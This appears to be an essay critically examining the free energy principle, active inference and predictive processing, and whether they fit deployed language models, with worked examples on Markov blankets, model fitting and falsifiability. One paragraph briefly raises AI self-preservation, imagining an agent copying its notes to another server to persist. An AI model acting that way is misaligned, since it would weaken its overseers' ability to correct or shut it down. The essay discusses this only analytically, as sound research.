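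Another difficulty is the theory's assumption about how states move. At steady state, part of the flow moves toward more probable states, and the rest, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable ones. The derivation leaves out any solenoidal flow that links internal states to the blanket, but Biehl and colleagues found systems that have such links and also have a blanket in both senses of the term. A later version assumes that these links don't exist. Under its assumptions, sensory states can influence internal states only through active states, as if an eye could inform the brain only by way of the muscles.

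The next step in the derivation is the claim that the internal states encode a belief about the outside, and that the system changes in the direction that reduces the free energy of that belief. Biehl and colleagues found counterexamples in which no suitable belief exists. Even when one exists, it may not be the correct posterior. The original proof relies on the inference that the gap between the belief and the posterior must be at its minimum because its slope is zero, but a plateau also has zero slope. This gap is the excess of free energy over surprise from the wet-ground example, and Biehl and colleagues showed it can be arbitrarily large.

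Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by attributing the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket's state, rather than to the actual one. But anyone could calculate the most likely state from the blanket alone, so it is unclear in what sense the inside holds the belief.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) investigated how many systems meet the theory's assumptions. They took the simplest candidates, in which all influences are linear and weak. These systems have an approximate Markov blanket, because the remaining link between inside and outside depends on products of two weak influences. If each influence has a strength of 0.1, on a scale where every variable decays at a rate of 1, the remaining correlation is only about 0.005. The circulating links are much harder to remove, because influences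 between the parts must be equally strong in both directions. Ordinary perception fails this condition, since a lamp affects an eye far more than the eye affects the lamp.

They also criticised using the average flow to infer how the system behaves. The average flow is the average of the directions in which the system is heading whenever the blanket has a certain value, so it ignores how the system got there. Aguilera and colleagues describe a two-variable system that spirals in towards a central point while its average flow is directed away from it. In the weakly coupled systems, the average flow was a valid guide only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it.

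These results are for weak, linear influences, but a language model is strongly nonlinear. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinearity to make the problems worse but leave the question to future work.

### The path-based reply

Defenders of the FEP accepted much of this. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but thought that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted surprise and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) called Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. On this view, the FEP explains little of interest about linear systems because, on average, they settle to a fixed point. Sakthivadivel conjectured that a formulation based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory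 power.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) works out such a formulation. It assigns probabilities to whole histories, such as a room warming from 17 to 20 degrees between six and seven o'clock, whereas the older formulation assigns them to states, such as the room being at 20 degrees. The newer one needs no steady state, and the noise doesn't have to be white. It also stops the leak in the four-variable example, because the blanket now includes its own past values.

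Several assumptions remain:

- The system still follows a Langevin equation, with smooth Gaussian noise of the same strength in every state.
- The flow does not change over the period in question.
- Inside and outside do not influence each other directly, and their random disturbances are independent.
- Different histories of the blanket lead to different most likely histories of the inside. Otherwise the inside could not encode which history took place.

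The mathematics is exact for linear flows, but for other flows it is accurate only over short times. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) complain in *From Physics to Sentience* that unspecified time scales and tacit assumptions make individual claims difficult or impossible to evaluate.

Dropping the steady state also has a drawback. *On Bayesian Mechanics* acknowledges that the path-based version implies nothing specific about the form of the flow, and that many different trajectories minimise free energy equally well. Leventov, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, warns that it may be unfair to judge the FEP by work from before 2022. But he also points out that in the path-based version, the inside of a system encodes beliefs about what is happening outside over the same period, but not about the future. He therefore suspects that the FEP by itself is not a theory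 of agency.

### A deployed language model, condition by condition

A chatbot whose training is finished, and whose weights therefore stay fixed, continues a conversation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a forward pass, its network processes the context window (the text it takes as input) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token and adds it to the context window, and the cycle repeats.

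A language model's text generation is a poor fit for a Langevin equation. Text changes in jumps, so it has no rate of change, and smooth noise suits it even less than white noise does. The forward pass is deterministic apart from small rounding differences, so sampling is the only real source of randomness. The path-based formulation requires noise of constant strength, but the amount of randomness in sampling varies with the text. For example, a choice between two tokens has a variance of 0.25 if they are equally likely, but 0.09 if the odds are nine to one.

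A defender could apply the FEP to the computer chip instead, where voltages do fluctuate continuously. But engineers design digital circuits so that these fluctuations do not affect the result. Any conclusion about the chip would also tell us little about language models in particular, since the same chip could be running a spreadsheet.

An ordinary conversation has no steady state either, because it starts with a prompt, gets longer and stops. But suppose a model runs forever on its own output, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window that holds only the last 1,000. The text in the window then forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. If the sampler can always draw any token, this chain must have a steady state. However, 10^5,000 different texts fit into the window, and no run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them, so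 nobody could check the full distribution by observation.

*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) treats such agents as Markov chains. Detailed balance means that the chain is as likely to go round any closed loop of states in one direction as in the other. An agent with this property would be in equilibrium, like coffee that has cooled to room temperature. Free-energy theorists model living things using steady states that break detailed balance.

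A chatbot satisfies the Markov blanket condition if we take the network's activity as the inside, the user's mind as the outside and the complete transcript as the blanket. The weights and the transcript together determine the activity, so the activity carries no information about the user beyond what the transcript contains. The latest message alone would not be enough, because earlier messages influenced both the network's activity and the user's mind. But a program that counts the letters in the transcript also satisfies the condition. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses Markov blankets in its own theory of agency, explicitly denies that having one makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent.

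So neither formulation of the FEP's theorem lets us conclude that a chatbot performs inference. The chatbot might still run active inference for other reasons. Patrick Kenny's *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* formulates active inference without appealing to the FEP, for systems that change state in discrete steps. Biehl and colleagues likewise say their objections do not affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. Showing that a chatbot fits such a process theory would require evidence from its network.

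### Where the system ends

The chatbot passed the blanket test because of where we drew the boundary. Suppose it knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, although nobody has mentioned Australia in the conversation. It learned this from the training text. If we count the weights as part of the inside and allow that they could have turned out differently, the transcript alone no longer separates inside from outside. The blanket then has to include the training text as well.

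Each of the following boundaries is reasonable for some purpose.

| Boundary | Inside | Senses | Actions | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, during pretraining | The network's parameters | Training text | None | The parameters, in every copy |
| One conversation | The network's activity | The user's messages | The tokens it writes | Nothing after the conversation |
| Model plus tools | The network's activity, its notes and its files | Web pages, incoming messages | Commands, outgoing messages | Notes and files, possibly for months |

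The choice determines what kind of thing the system is. Friston and colleagues call a thing without active states inert, and they restrict claims about minds to active things. A chatbot in conversation would be active, but a network in pretraining, when it learns to predict existing text, would be inert because its outputs do not change the text it receives.

Friston and colleagues also define "strange" things, whose actions affect their insides only by way of their senses, and suggest that these may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. A chatbot reads its own tokens directly, so it is not strange. If we decided to count the tokens it rereads as sensory, it would meet this part of the definition without any change to the program. (Strange things must also be nearly free of random fluctuations, which would still exclude a chatbot with ordinary sampling.)

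An alignment researcher who asks whether an AI system acts to preserve itself has to decide what counts as the system. The free energy principle (FEP) does not determine whether it is the weights, the conversation, or the model together with its tools. Ending a conversation does nothing to the weights, and an agent that copies its notes to another server may preserve the model-plus-tools system while leaving the weights unchanged.

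Defenders can reply that there is no need to pick just one boundary. *On Bayesian Mechanics* stresses that a blanket is a boundary among states and need not be a boundary in space, so systems can be nested, like cells in a body. That is reasonable, but anyone making a claim about an AI's beliefs or goals still has to specify which system has them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents algorithms that look for blankets in data and let the boundary change over time. These might help with a group of agents that keep exchanging files. The researcher would still have to choose what to record, and activations, transcripts and server logs could easily yield different boundaries.

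### Explicit and implicit prediction

Language models learn by predicting text, which can make them look like active inference agents whatever their boundaries. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects to using the word "prediction" for two different things. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather makes explicit predictions by producing a signal now that is optimised to approximate a later one. A thermostat set to 20 degrees "predicts" 20 degrees only in the implicit sense that it acts to bring about that temperature.

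We can tell a forecaster from a thermostat by disconnecting the heater. If the room cools to 12 degrees, a forecaster should revise its forecast towards 12, but the thermostat will keep signalling for heat until the room reaches 20.

Pretraining explicitly trains the network to predict the next token. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This is the token's surprise, so training lowers average surprise, as active inference would. But because the training text is fixed, the network can lower its loss only by improving its predictions, whereas an active inference agent can also change what it will observe.

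Suppose a chatbot is about to answer a question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and that the user's reply would have an average surprise of 3 after "yes" and 0.5 after "no". Adding the surprise of the answer itself gives a total of 0.11 + 3 = 3.11 for "yes" and 2.30 + 0.5 = 2.80 for "no". An agent that acted to keep its surprise low would say "no", but ordinary sampling produces "yes" nine times out of ten. Pretraining does not train the network to do otherwise, because the loss never depended on the effects of the network's own words.

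According to Kenny, a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism's also depend on the requirement that its future sensations fit the steady state it must maintain. The pretraining loss contains no such requirement.

Developers usually go on to train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which does reward them for the effects of what they write. This may give them goals, but the goals then come from the reward, and calling the result active inference needs a separate argument. (Kulveit and colleagues make a broader case for the label.)

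Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act require different algorithms, because a learner sees what it should have predicted after a failed prediction, but nothing shows it which action would have been better after a failed one. Leventov replies that a brain couples the two processes, so it also makes sense to study them as one system. He compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. This is a fair point about brains, but pretraining doesn't involve learning to act, so there is nothing to couple with prediction.

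Leventov mainly objects that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction. He overstates this, because Byrnes defines the explicit kind in the sentence about weather forecasts. But the definition leaves some cases open, such as a heating controller that has learned to switch on before people get up. The controller may contain an explicit forecast of when they will wake, or it may have learned when to switch on without one.

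Free-energy theorists have little reason to reject the distinction, because they could also express it in their own terms, by treating the thermostat's 20 degrees as a fixed prior, like an animal's normal body temperature. Leventov suspects the issue belongs to a long philosophical debate about representation, which he admits he barely understands. A researcher studying an artificial network can make progress without settling that debate. They can find an internal signal, name the later event it is supposed to match, and measure how closely it does so.

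### How much evidence from brains carries over

Leventov sees the *Pong*-playing neurons in the DishBrain study as possible evidence for the step from the FEP to active inference. He says he would be surprised if that step did not also hold for deep neural networks, but he gives no argument for extending it to them.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that argument. Let B be the hypothesis that brains run active inference, and N the hypothesis that a certain network does. If a brain experiment bears on the network only through B, then

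change in P(N) = [P(N|B) − P(N|not B)] × change in P(B)

Suppose an experiment raises P(B) from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who thinks that brains and this network work alike might put P(N|B) at 0.8 and P(N|not B) at 0.1, so P(N) rises from 0.31 to 0.52. Someone who sees little connection might put these probabilities at 0.25 and 0.15, so P(N) rises only from 0.18 to 0.21. Both accept the experiment, but they disagree about whether the network shares whatever produced the result in the brain.

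There are at least three reasons to doubt that the theory's assumptions hold for a language model. First, living neurons can change their connections while they play a game, but a deployed language model has fixed weights, so anything it learns during a game has to come from the text in its context window. Even in training, its weights change by backpropagation, and neuroscientists have not established that brains use anything equivalent. Second, an animal has to regulate its temperature and blood sugar, while a network trained on text has neither to regulate. Third, an animal learns from the consequences of its own movements, while pretraining text mostly records what people did and said.

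Evidence carries over better from brains to networks when it depends on something they share. Language models learn by predicting their input and correcting the errors (self-supervised learning), and according to Byrnes the cortex does too. A finding about how any good predictor represents the hidden causes of its input might therefore hold for both. But a finding about how hunger directs attention would apply to a network only if the network had some counterpart of hunger.

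It may be easier to run the experiment on the network itself. A researcher could have a language model play a simple text game, without ever mentioning a goal, and follow each hit with orderly text and each miss with gibberish. If the model started to hit more often than in control games where the text after a move didn't depend on whether it hit or missed, this would be better evidence about that model than any experiment on a dish of neurons.

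## Measuring how much the theory rules out

Suppose an AI agent plays a text game with two doors. The left door always hides a coin and the right door a key, and the agent opens the left door 80% of the time. A researcher can fit an active inference model to this frequency perfectly, but the fit is no evidence for active inference, because the model could have fit any other frequency just as well.

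In active inference, an agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy. If a plan has one certain outcome, and the agent can clearly see which outcome it got, there is no uncertainty to reduce. G is −ln of the outcome's probability under the agent's preferences, so exp(−G) is that probability. Preferences of 0.8 for coins and 0.2 for keys give G = 0.22 for the left door (coins) and 1.61 for the right (keys), and the model agent opens the left door 80% of the time. If the real agent had opened it 37% of the time, preferences of 0.37 and 0.63 would have fitted.

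Many versions of the theory also multiply G by a precision, which controls how consistently the agent picks the better plan. With a precision of 2, preferences of 0.67 and 0.33 also reproduce the 80%, so the researcher cannot tell from the choices how strongly the agent prefers coins.

### Holding the preferences fixed

The model starts to exclude results once the same preferences have to explain choices in more than one task. Suppose the agent also chooses keys over maps 80% of the time. It then prefers coins to keys by 4 to 1 and keys to maps by 4 to 1, so it must prefer coins to maps by 16 to 1 and should choose a coin over a map 94% of the time. If it chooses the coin only 60% of the time, no fixed preferences fit all three results.

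The model rules out more as the number of outcomes grows. With two outcomes, there is one choice frequency to explain and one free preference, so no frequency is left to test the model. With three outcomes, there are three pairs, each with its own frequency, but only two free preferences, which leaves one frequency that could prove the model wrong. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs and nine free preferences, which leaves 36.

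This count assumes that the precision is also fixed. If a researcher is allowed to lower it to about 0.15 for the coin-and-map task, the model can produce the 60%. It then rules out only that the agent takes the map more often than the coin. If the preferences can also change from room to room, the model rules out nothing.

Passing the 94% test would not distinguish active inference from reinforcement learning. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), active inference reduces to conventional schemes such as reinforcement learning when there is no uncertainty about hidden states, so a reinforcement learner with fixed rewards could also pass.

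### The complete class theorem

An observer can also make behaviour look rational by choosing which beliefs to attribute to the agent. The general result is the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Friston and colleagues state it loosely, saying that for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some prior makes the behaviour Bayes optimal, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss under that prior. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) includes the missing condition that the decision rule must be admissible, which means that no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and strictly better in at least one. With that condition, the theorem holds if there are finitely many states, observations and actions and rules may involve chance. Infinite cases need further technical conditions.

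A gardener looks at the ground each morning and decides whether to water. As in the earlier example, the ground is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.3 if it did not. Watering carries a loss of 1, and failing to water when it did not rain carries a loss of 4. The gardener could follow any of four simple rules.

| Rule | Prior probability of rain that makes it best |
|---|---|
| Always water | Below 0.5 |
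| Water only if the ground is dry | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Never water | Above 0.95 |
| Water only if the ground is wet | None |

The last rule is inadmissible. Its average loss is 0.9 if it rained and 3.1 if it did not. A gardener who ignored the ground and watered at random on nine mornings in ten would have the same average loss of 0.9 if it rained and only 1.3 if it did not.

So an observer who knows the costs and likelihoods can make three of the four rules look optimal by choosing only the prior. If the observer can also choose the likelihoods, they can make the fourth rule, watering only wet ground, look optimal too. It is sensible if the gardener thinks rain has a 50% chance and has swapped the two likelihoods. Anyone who calls an agent Bayesian should therefore state which of these quantities they measured and which they chose to fit the behaviour.

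Isomura and colleagues apply the theorem to neural networks, writing that any network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. By that standard, a useless network is as Bayesian as a good one. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't specify the generative model for a given network, and *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* likewise treats finding that model as the harder problem. Isomura and colleagues solved it for one class, small two-layer recurrent networks whose activity and learning minimise the same cost. This result is more informative because it specifies what the network's activity is supposed to represent, but it doesn't cover the transformers behind today's chatbots.

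*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that any system that attains a steady state will appear Bayes optimal, even in how it explores. Friston and colleagues concede that whether such a description fits the system's internal processes "is a question that cannot be answered". They are referring to sciences where researchers must infer those processes from inputs and outputs. An AI researcher, by contrast, can look inside the network for the beliefs that the description attributes to it.

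### The price of a free setting

Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A vague theory gives each a probability of 0.1. A sharp theory gives 0.73 to one of them and 0.03 to each of the other nine. If the result with probability 0.73 under the sharp theory occurs, the evidence favours the sharp theory by 0.73/0.1, or 7.3 to 1. If any other result occurs, the evidence favours the vague theory by 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely would give the sharp one a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

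A vague theory can pass for a sharp one if it has an adjustable setting. Suppose there are ten possible settings, each of which gives a probability of 0.73 to a different one of ten results and 0.03 to each of the others. If there is no reason beforehand to prefer one setting, every result has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.1, the same as under a theory that treats all ten results as equally likely. Whatever the experiment finds, the theory's supporters can then choose the setting that fits and report that their model gave the result a probability of 0.73.

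The theory recovers most of its content if its supporters can't change the dial's setting after the first result. The setting that matches that result is probably the right one, so in a repeat of the experiment the theory gives the same result a probability of 0.54 and each of the others about 0.05. Fixing the preferences also restored most of the content of the model of the text-game agent.

Psychologists have often accepted quantitative theories because they fit data closely. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, call this a mistake. A good fit does not show what range of results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, or how likely they were beforehand. They add that no theory supported mainly by good fits seems to have led to demonstrable progress.

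Their point about how firmly the data exclude other results is easy to overlook. In the coin-and-map task, an agent with fixed preferences should take the coin in 94% of choices. If it takes the coin in 17 of 20 choices, or 85%, the prediction may still be right, since an agent with a true rate of 94% would take the coin 17 times or fewer in about one set of 20 choices in nine. Taking the coin in 170 of 200 choices is also a rate of 85%, but that result is more than five standard deviations below the prediction. The likelihood of other results matters too. If everybody already knew that the agent preferred coins to maps, a theory that predicted only "more than half" was in no danger of being wrong.

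### How predictive processing absorbs failures

The free settings are harder to spot when a theory is stated in words. *Predict this* (Samara, 2026) reviews how predictive processing explanations drift when researchers leave their commitments implicit. Sometimes they rename attention as "precision" or expectation as a "prior" without saying what the new word adds. If a chatbot answers better after a user tells it to concentrate on the second paragraph, saying that the instruction raised the paragraph's precision does not explain the improvement.

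Researchers can also change their claim about what is being predicted. A brain might be predicting a sound, an outcome, its own next action or somebody's intention. If a researcher expects a language model's activity to change sharply at an odd word and it does not, the researcher can still say that the model was predicting the topic, which the odd word did not change.

Precision is the most flexible of these terms, because it can amplify or mute an error as required. In a well-known experiment, people count the passes between basketball players in white, and about half of them fail to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. The gorilla should cause a large prediction error. *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* (Bowman, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theory can accommodate the result by assuming that the task lowers the precision of anything black, which mutes the error.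 If everybody had noticed the gorilla, the theory could have used the large error to explain that result too.

Psychiatry has similar cases. Alotaibi (2026), in *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, reports that in some models psychosis results from sensory errors with too much precision, while in others it results from weak priors at higher levels. For autism, some researchers propose weak priors and others inflexible ones, and both proposals can explain rigid behaviour. Competing hypotheses are fine, but until somebody measures the precision independently of the symptoms, predictive processing as a whole counts as supported whichever hypothesis fits.

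Defenders of a theory can also respond to a missing effect by changing the level of description. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) describes recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques that did not show the expected weaker response to repeated stimuli. Defenders suggested that the effect might exist at other scales or only in certain tasks. They may be right, but the suggestion isn't testable until they name the scale or the task.

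### The dark room

A creature that wanted only to avoid prediction errors should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in it. Animals don't do this, so the simplest version of the theory is false. Samara cites Sun and Firestone (2020), who use this dark-room problem to show that the idea of minimising prediction error is too permissive without constraints.

The usual fix relies on the fixed priors that Kulveit described, which make an empty dark room surprising to an animal that expects food and warmth. Suppose the animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being near food and 0.1 to being without it. Each observation in the empty room then has a surprise of 2.30, compared with 0.11 near food, so the animal should leave.

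But the same repair can also fit the opposite behaviour. For a bear that spends the winter in a den, a theorist can swap the two numbers, and the model bear stays where it is. If theorists infer the priors from the behaviour, the repair removes a false prediction without supplying a new one. The repaired theory makes a prediction only when something else sets the priors, such as the animal's metabolism. An animal that runs short of energy after two days should then leave at about that time, and it should stay longer if somebody feeds and warms it in the dark. If it was fed and warm but still left early, this list of priors would be wrong or incomplete.

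The designer of an artificial agent can write down its objective, so theorists don't have to guess at hidden priors. An agent that can choose where to point a camera, and is rewarded only for predicting the next image correctly, should learn to stare at a blank wall. If its training worked and it still persistently looked elsewhere, the theorist could not explain this by a hidden preference, such as one for food.

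### How serious the charge of emptiness is

Mangalam argues that researchers rarely give up the Bayesian brain when results contradict it. Instead, they adjust the priors, blame the brain's limited computing power, say only that the brain behaves "as if" it were Bayesian, or move to another level of analysis. Two preprints go further. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the free energy principle (FEP) "fundamentally unscientific", says it has not produced one novel, testable prediction, and argues that neuroscientists should retire it. *Against predictive processing* argues that they should also abandon predictive processing.

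The complaint that the FEP is unfalsifiable will not trouble defenders who already regard it as mathematics, but it has more force against the theories built on the FEP. Yet Mangalam's own paper lists results that would count against the Bayesian brain. For instance, the neurons that supposedly signal prediction errors might respond no differently when expectations are violated, or the strength of neural responses might stay the same when uncertainty changes. If such results are possible, the theory does rule something out, and the complaint is really about how researchers would react to them. One item on the list even gives defenders a way to dismiss contrary results, because departures from Bayes-optimal behaviour count only if noise, heuristics or approximation cannot explain them.

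Proponents expect to be wrong about some things. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, Andy Clark, a philosopher who champions the predictive brain, accepts that much of that view may well be false. Friston and Parr say the framework generates hypotheses about anatomy and physiology, and these can be wrong.

More moderate critics look for parts of the theory that can be made specific. According to Samara, recent reviews, including one by Hodson, Mehta and Smith (2024), find mixed support for predictive coding and active inference, partly because vague constructs make several claims hard to falsify. Bowman and colleagues show how to make one of these constructs, precision, less vague.

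Basic predictive coding implies that an expected stimulus evokes a smaller brain response than an unexpected one. Some experiments find the opposite, and defenders explain this by saying that the brain gives expected stimuli more precision. Bowman and colleagues simulated a simple circuit in which precision controls how readily neurons respond to their input. Raising precision from 0 to 0.54 increased responsiveness from 0.05 to about 0.45, enough to make the response to the expected stimulus the larger one. But the response also came earlier and had a higher frequency.

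Bowman and colleagues contrast this with a mechanism in which an expected stimulus recruits more neurons, which makes the response larger but not earlier. A response to an expected stimulus that is larger but not earlier would therefore count against predictive coding, and precision could not explain it. In a 1991 study by Mangun and Hillyard, people responded more strongly to a target that appeared where a cue had led them to expect it, and most of the recordings looked more like the effect of extra neurons than of extra precision. Bowman and colleagues offer the study as an experiment that others could adapt into a proper test, not as a refutation.

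Their approach carries over to artificial networks, except for the timing test, because every forward pass of a transformer goes through the same layers. Anyone who infers from one result that a network gives a paragraph high precision should name a second result that must follow. For example, other changes to the same paragraph should also have an unusually large effect on the answer.

### Samara's five commitments, for a neural network

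Samara proposes that authors state five things when they explain a result in terms of predictive processing without a full mathematical model. The first is what the system predicts and over what period. The second is how they will measure prediction error and in which direction it should change. The third is which kind of uncertainty or precision matters and how they will vary or measure it. The fourth is how the system reduces the error. The fifth, which Samara gives the most weight, is a rival explanation and a result on which the two explanations disagree.

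The paper uses anxiety as an example. Anxious people may have overly precise priors about threatening bodily states, or their brains may give too little precision to signals from the body, such as heartbeats. A study that found only that anxious people do worse on a heartbeat task could fit either explanation. But the first explanation predicts that changing people's expectations should have a stronger effect than changing the quality of the signals, and the second predicts the opposite.

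The same question arises with a chatbot. Suppose a company moved its head office from Paris to Lyon after the chatbot's training ended. The chatbot reads a document reporting the move, but still answers "Paris" when asked where the head office is. The table shows how the five commitments apply to two explanations of this answer.

| Commitment | The chatbot's prior is too strong | The chatbot gives the document too little weight |
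|---|---|---|
| What it predicts, and over what period | The company's true location, within one conversation | The words of the document, within one conversation |
| Measure of error, and expected direction | The probability of "Lyon" rises unusually slowly as more documents report the move | An internal signal of contradiction, identified using other companies, is unusually weak at the word "Lyon" |
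| Kind of precision, and how to vary it | Confidence in the old fact: compare famous and obscure companies | Trust in the document: compare official notices and garbled posts |
| How the error goes down | The network's activity changes while its weights stay fixed | The same |
| Result that separates them | The company's fame matters more | The document's quality matters more |

Measuring error in language models requires special care because their training loss is a prediction error by definition. A word to which the model assigns a low probability always produces a high loss, so reporting this as support for predictive processing would only confirm the definition. The table therefore uses a change over several documents in one column and an internal signal in the other.

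The study would also not rule out simpler explanations. A chatbot that just repeated the city it had most often seen next to a company's name would also be less likely to change its answer about famous companies. Samara acknowledges that meeting all five commitments does not guarantee a strong test, and that the checklist adds little when researchers compare fully specified models. Samara expects stronger evidence from models whose settings carry over from one task to another.

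### A falsification clause under the checklist

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, offer a new explanation of why brains and deep networks represent things in similar ways. Both have to predict with limited resources, so they have to compress what they learn. Compression favours features that stay reliable when conditions change. For example, a network could recognise cows by their shape or by the grass around them. Grass is a shortcut that fails when a cow is on a beach, and each such exception adds to the information the network must encode. Beyond some number of environments, which Dittrich and Kinne call E*, learning the shape requires less information than keeping the shortcut.

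The theory's proponents call it "falsifiable in a strong sense" and name results that would undermine it. In one test, researchers train at least 50 networks on the same task and measure whether those that compress more efficiently are also more robust to changed conditions. A correlation below 0.2 would count against the theory. In another test, shortcuts reverse from one environment to the next while the stable feature remains. The theory predicts that the penalty for relying on shortcuts will grow in proportion to the number of environments. It would count against the theory if the penalty did not grow this way beyond E*.

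This is far more specific than most unifying theories, and it easily meets Samara's first commitment, since in an image recognition test the networks predict the labels in a named dataset. The measure of error for networks is also clear, because it is the extra loss when conditions change. For brains, Dittrich and Kinne suggest adding up a known response to unexpected stimuli. If people behave as predicted but this response does not match the prediction, Dittrich and Kinne would revise the measure before rejecting the theory. That is reasonable for an untried measure, but brain recordings therefore cannot yet refute the theory.

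The correlation test can use any of eight measures of efficiency, because Dittrich and Kinne define efficiency in two ways and allow four kinds of resource (parameters, computation, memory and energy). If efficiency and robustness were unrelated, a single measure would reach a correlation of 0.2 across 50 networks about 8% of the time by chance. At least one of eight independent measures would reach it about half the time. These measures overlap, so the true figure would be between those two. One of the two definitions of efficiency also includes the extra loss under changed conditions, which is Dittrich and Kinne's measure of robustness, so some correlation is built in.

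In the shortcut test, the uncertain quantity is E*. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to represent a cow's shape and 50 bits to patch the shortcut for each new environment. After 20 environments, representing the shape takes fewer bits than patching, so E* is 20. If each patch takes only 10 bits, E* is 100. A study with 50 environments that found no effect would count against the theory in the first case but not in the second. Dittrich and Kinne say that extra capacity can make patching easy enough to push E* beyond any feasible amount of training, and they list calculating E* as an open problem.

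The prediction that shortcuts increase a network's loss has a different weakness, because it is almost certain to hold whether or not the theory is right about brains. If a shortcut points the right way in half the environments and the wrong way in the other half, a network that can see only the shortcut has to guess. It loses one bit per example on a yes-or-no question, while a network that uses the stable feature loses almost nothing, so the gap between their total losses grows steadily. Dittrich and Kinne deny that this growth is an artefact of choosing a weak comparison, but their shortcut networks by definition cannot represent the stable feature without patches. An informative test would measure which feature a network uses when it can learn either.

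They do best on the last commitment. The rival view they name is that brains and networks resemble each other simply because they see similar data, do similar tasks and have similar architectures. To test their view against this one, they propose to keep the data and architecture the same and vary only how conditions change during training. If the rival view is right, a network's accuracy on its ordinary task should largely explain how closely it resembles a brain. It should also matter whether the changes in training match those the animal experiences if their own view is right.

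Elsewhere they weaken this by also treating differences between brains and networks as "confirmations", because different resources should lead to different trade-offs. But a finding and its absence cannot both support a theory. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.5 and expects with probability 0.8 to find a certain similarity. If finding it would raise their confidence to 0.6, then failing to find it must lower their confidence to 0.1, because 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A difference can support the theory only if the theory predicted it, and then its absence would have counted against the theory.

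The paper already contains most of what a stricter clause needs. Researchers could estimate the two costs on one set of networks and use them to calculate E* for another. They might then predict that networks free to learn either feature will switch from grass to shape between 15 and 30 environments. If most still relied on grass after 30, the theory would fail the test.

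## Finding a prediction that rival accounts do not make

In a 2021 debate between two alignment researchers about how hard AI alignment is, Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky used it to argue that powerful AI will be dangerous by default. Ngo thought that a theory with such strong implications for systems nobody has built should also yield new insights about systems people can already observe.

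Yudkowsky answered that deep theories rarely get credit for their predictions, because common sense has usually made the same predictions already. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody, although without evolution organisms might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. Ngo replied that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already had. He thought advance predictions, derived and stated before anyone knows the result, were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky might be entitled to trust his own intuitions, but outsiders who cannot inspect them need other evidence.

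John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later offered a prediction about bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into B, B into C and C back into A, and each step uses energy. According to Wentworth, the theory implies that we can give every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The cell should therefore not run the whole cycle, because B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B and A more than C, which is impossible. If biologists found a cell that did run it, Wentworth would first look for a benefit missing from the analysis, such as a faster response to changes. If there was none, he would count the result heavily against the theory.

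That excuse is acceptable because it could turn out to be false. But the prediction doesn't distinguish expected utility theory from ordinary biology, since natural selection should also eliminate cells that waste energy. To distinguish them, we need a discriminating prediction, one on which the theory and a named rival disagree. The prediction doesn't have to be made before the observation. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Explaining the drift in 1915 still counted as evidence for general relativity, because the theory had no adjustable setting that Einstein could have used to produce that number.

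### Working out where two accounts disagree

The text-game agent that opened the coin door 80% of the time illustrates how to find the kind of result that Samara's fifth commitment requires. The rival here is a reinforcement learner that gets a fixed reward for each coin and a smaller one for each key. Both accounts must keep the settings that fitted the first task. For active inference, these are preferences of 0.8 for coins and 0.2 for keys, with a precision of 1.

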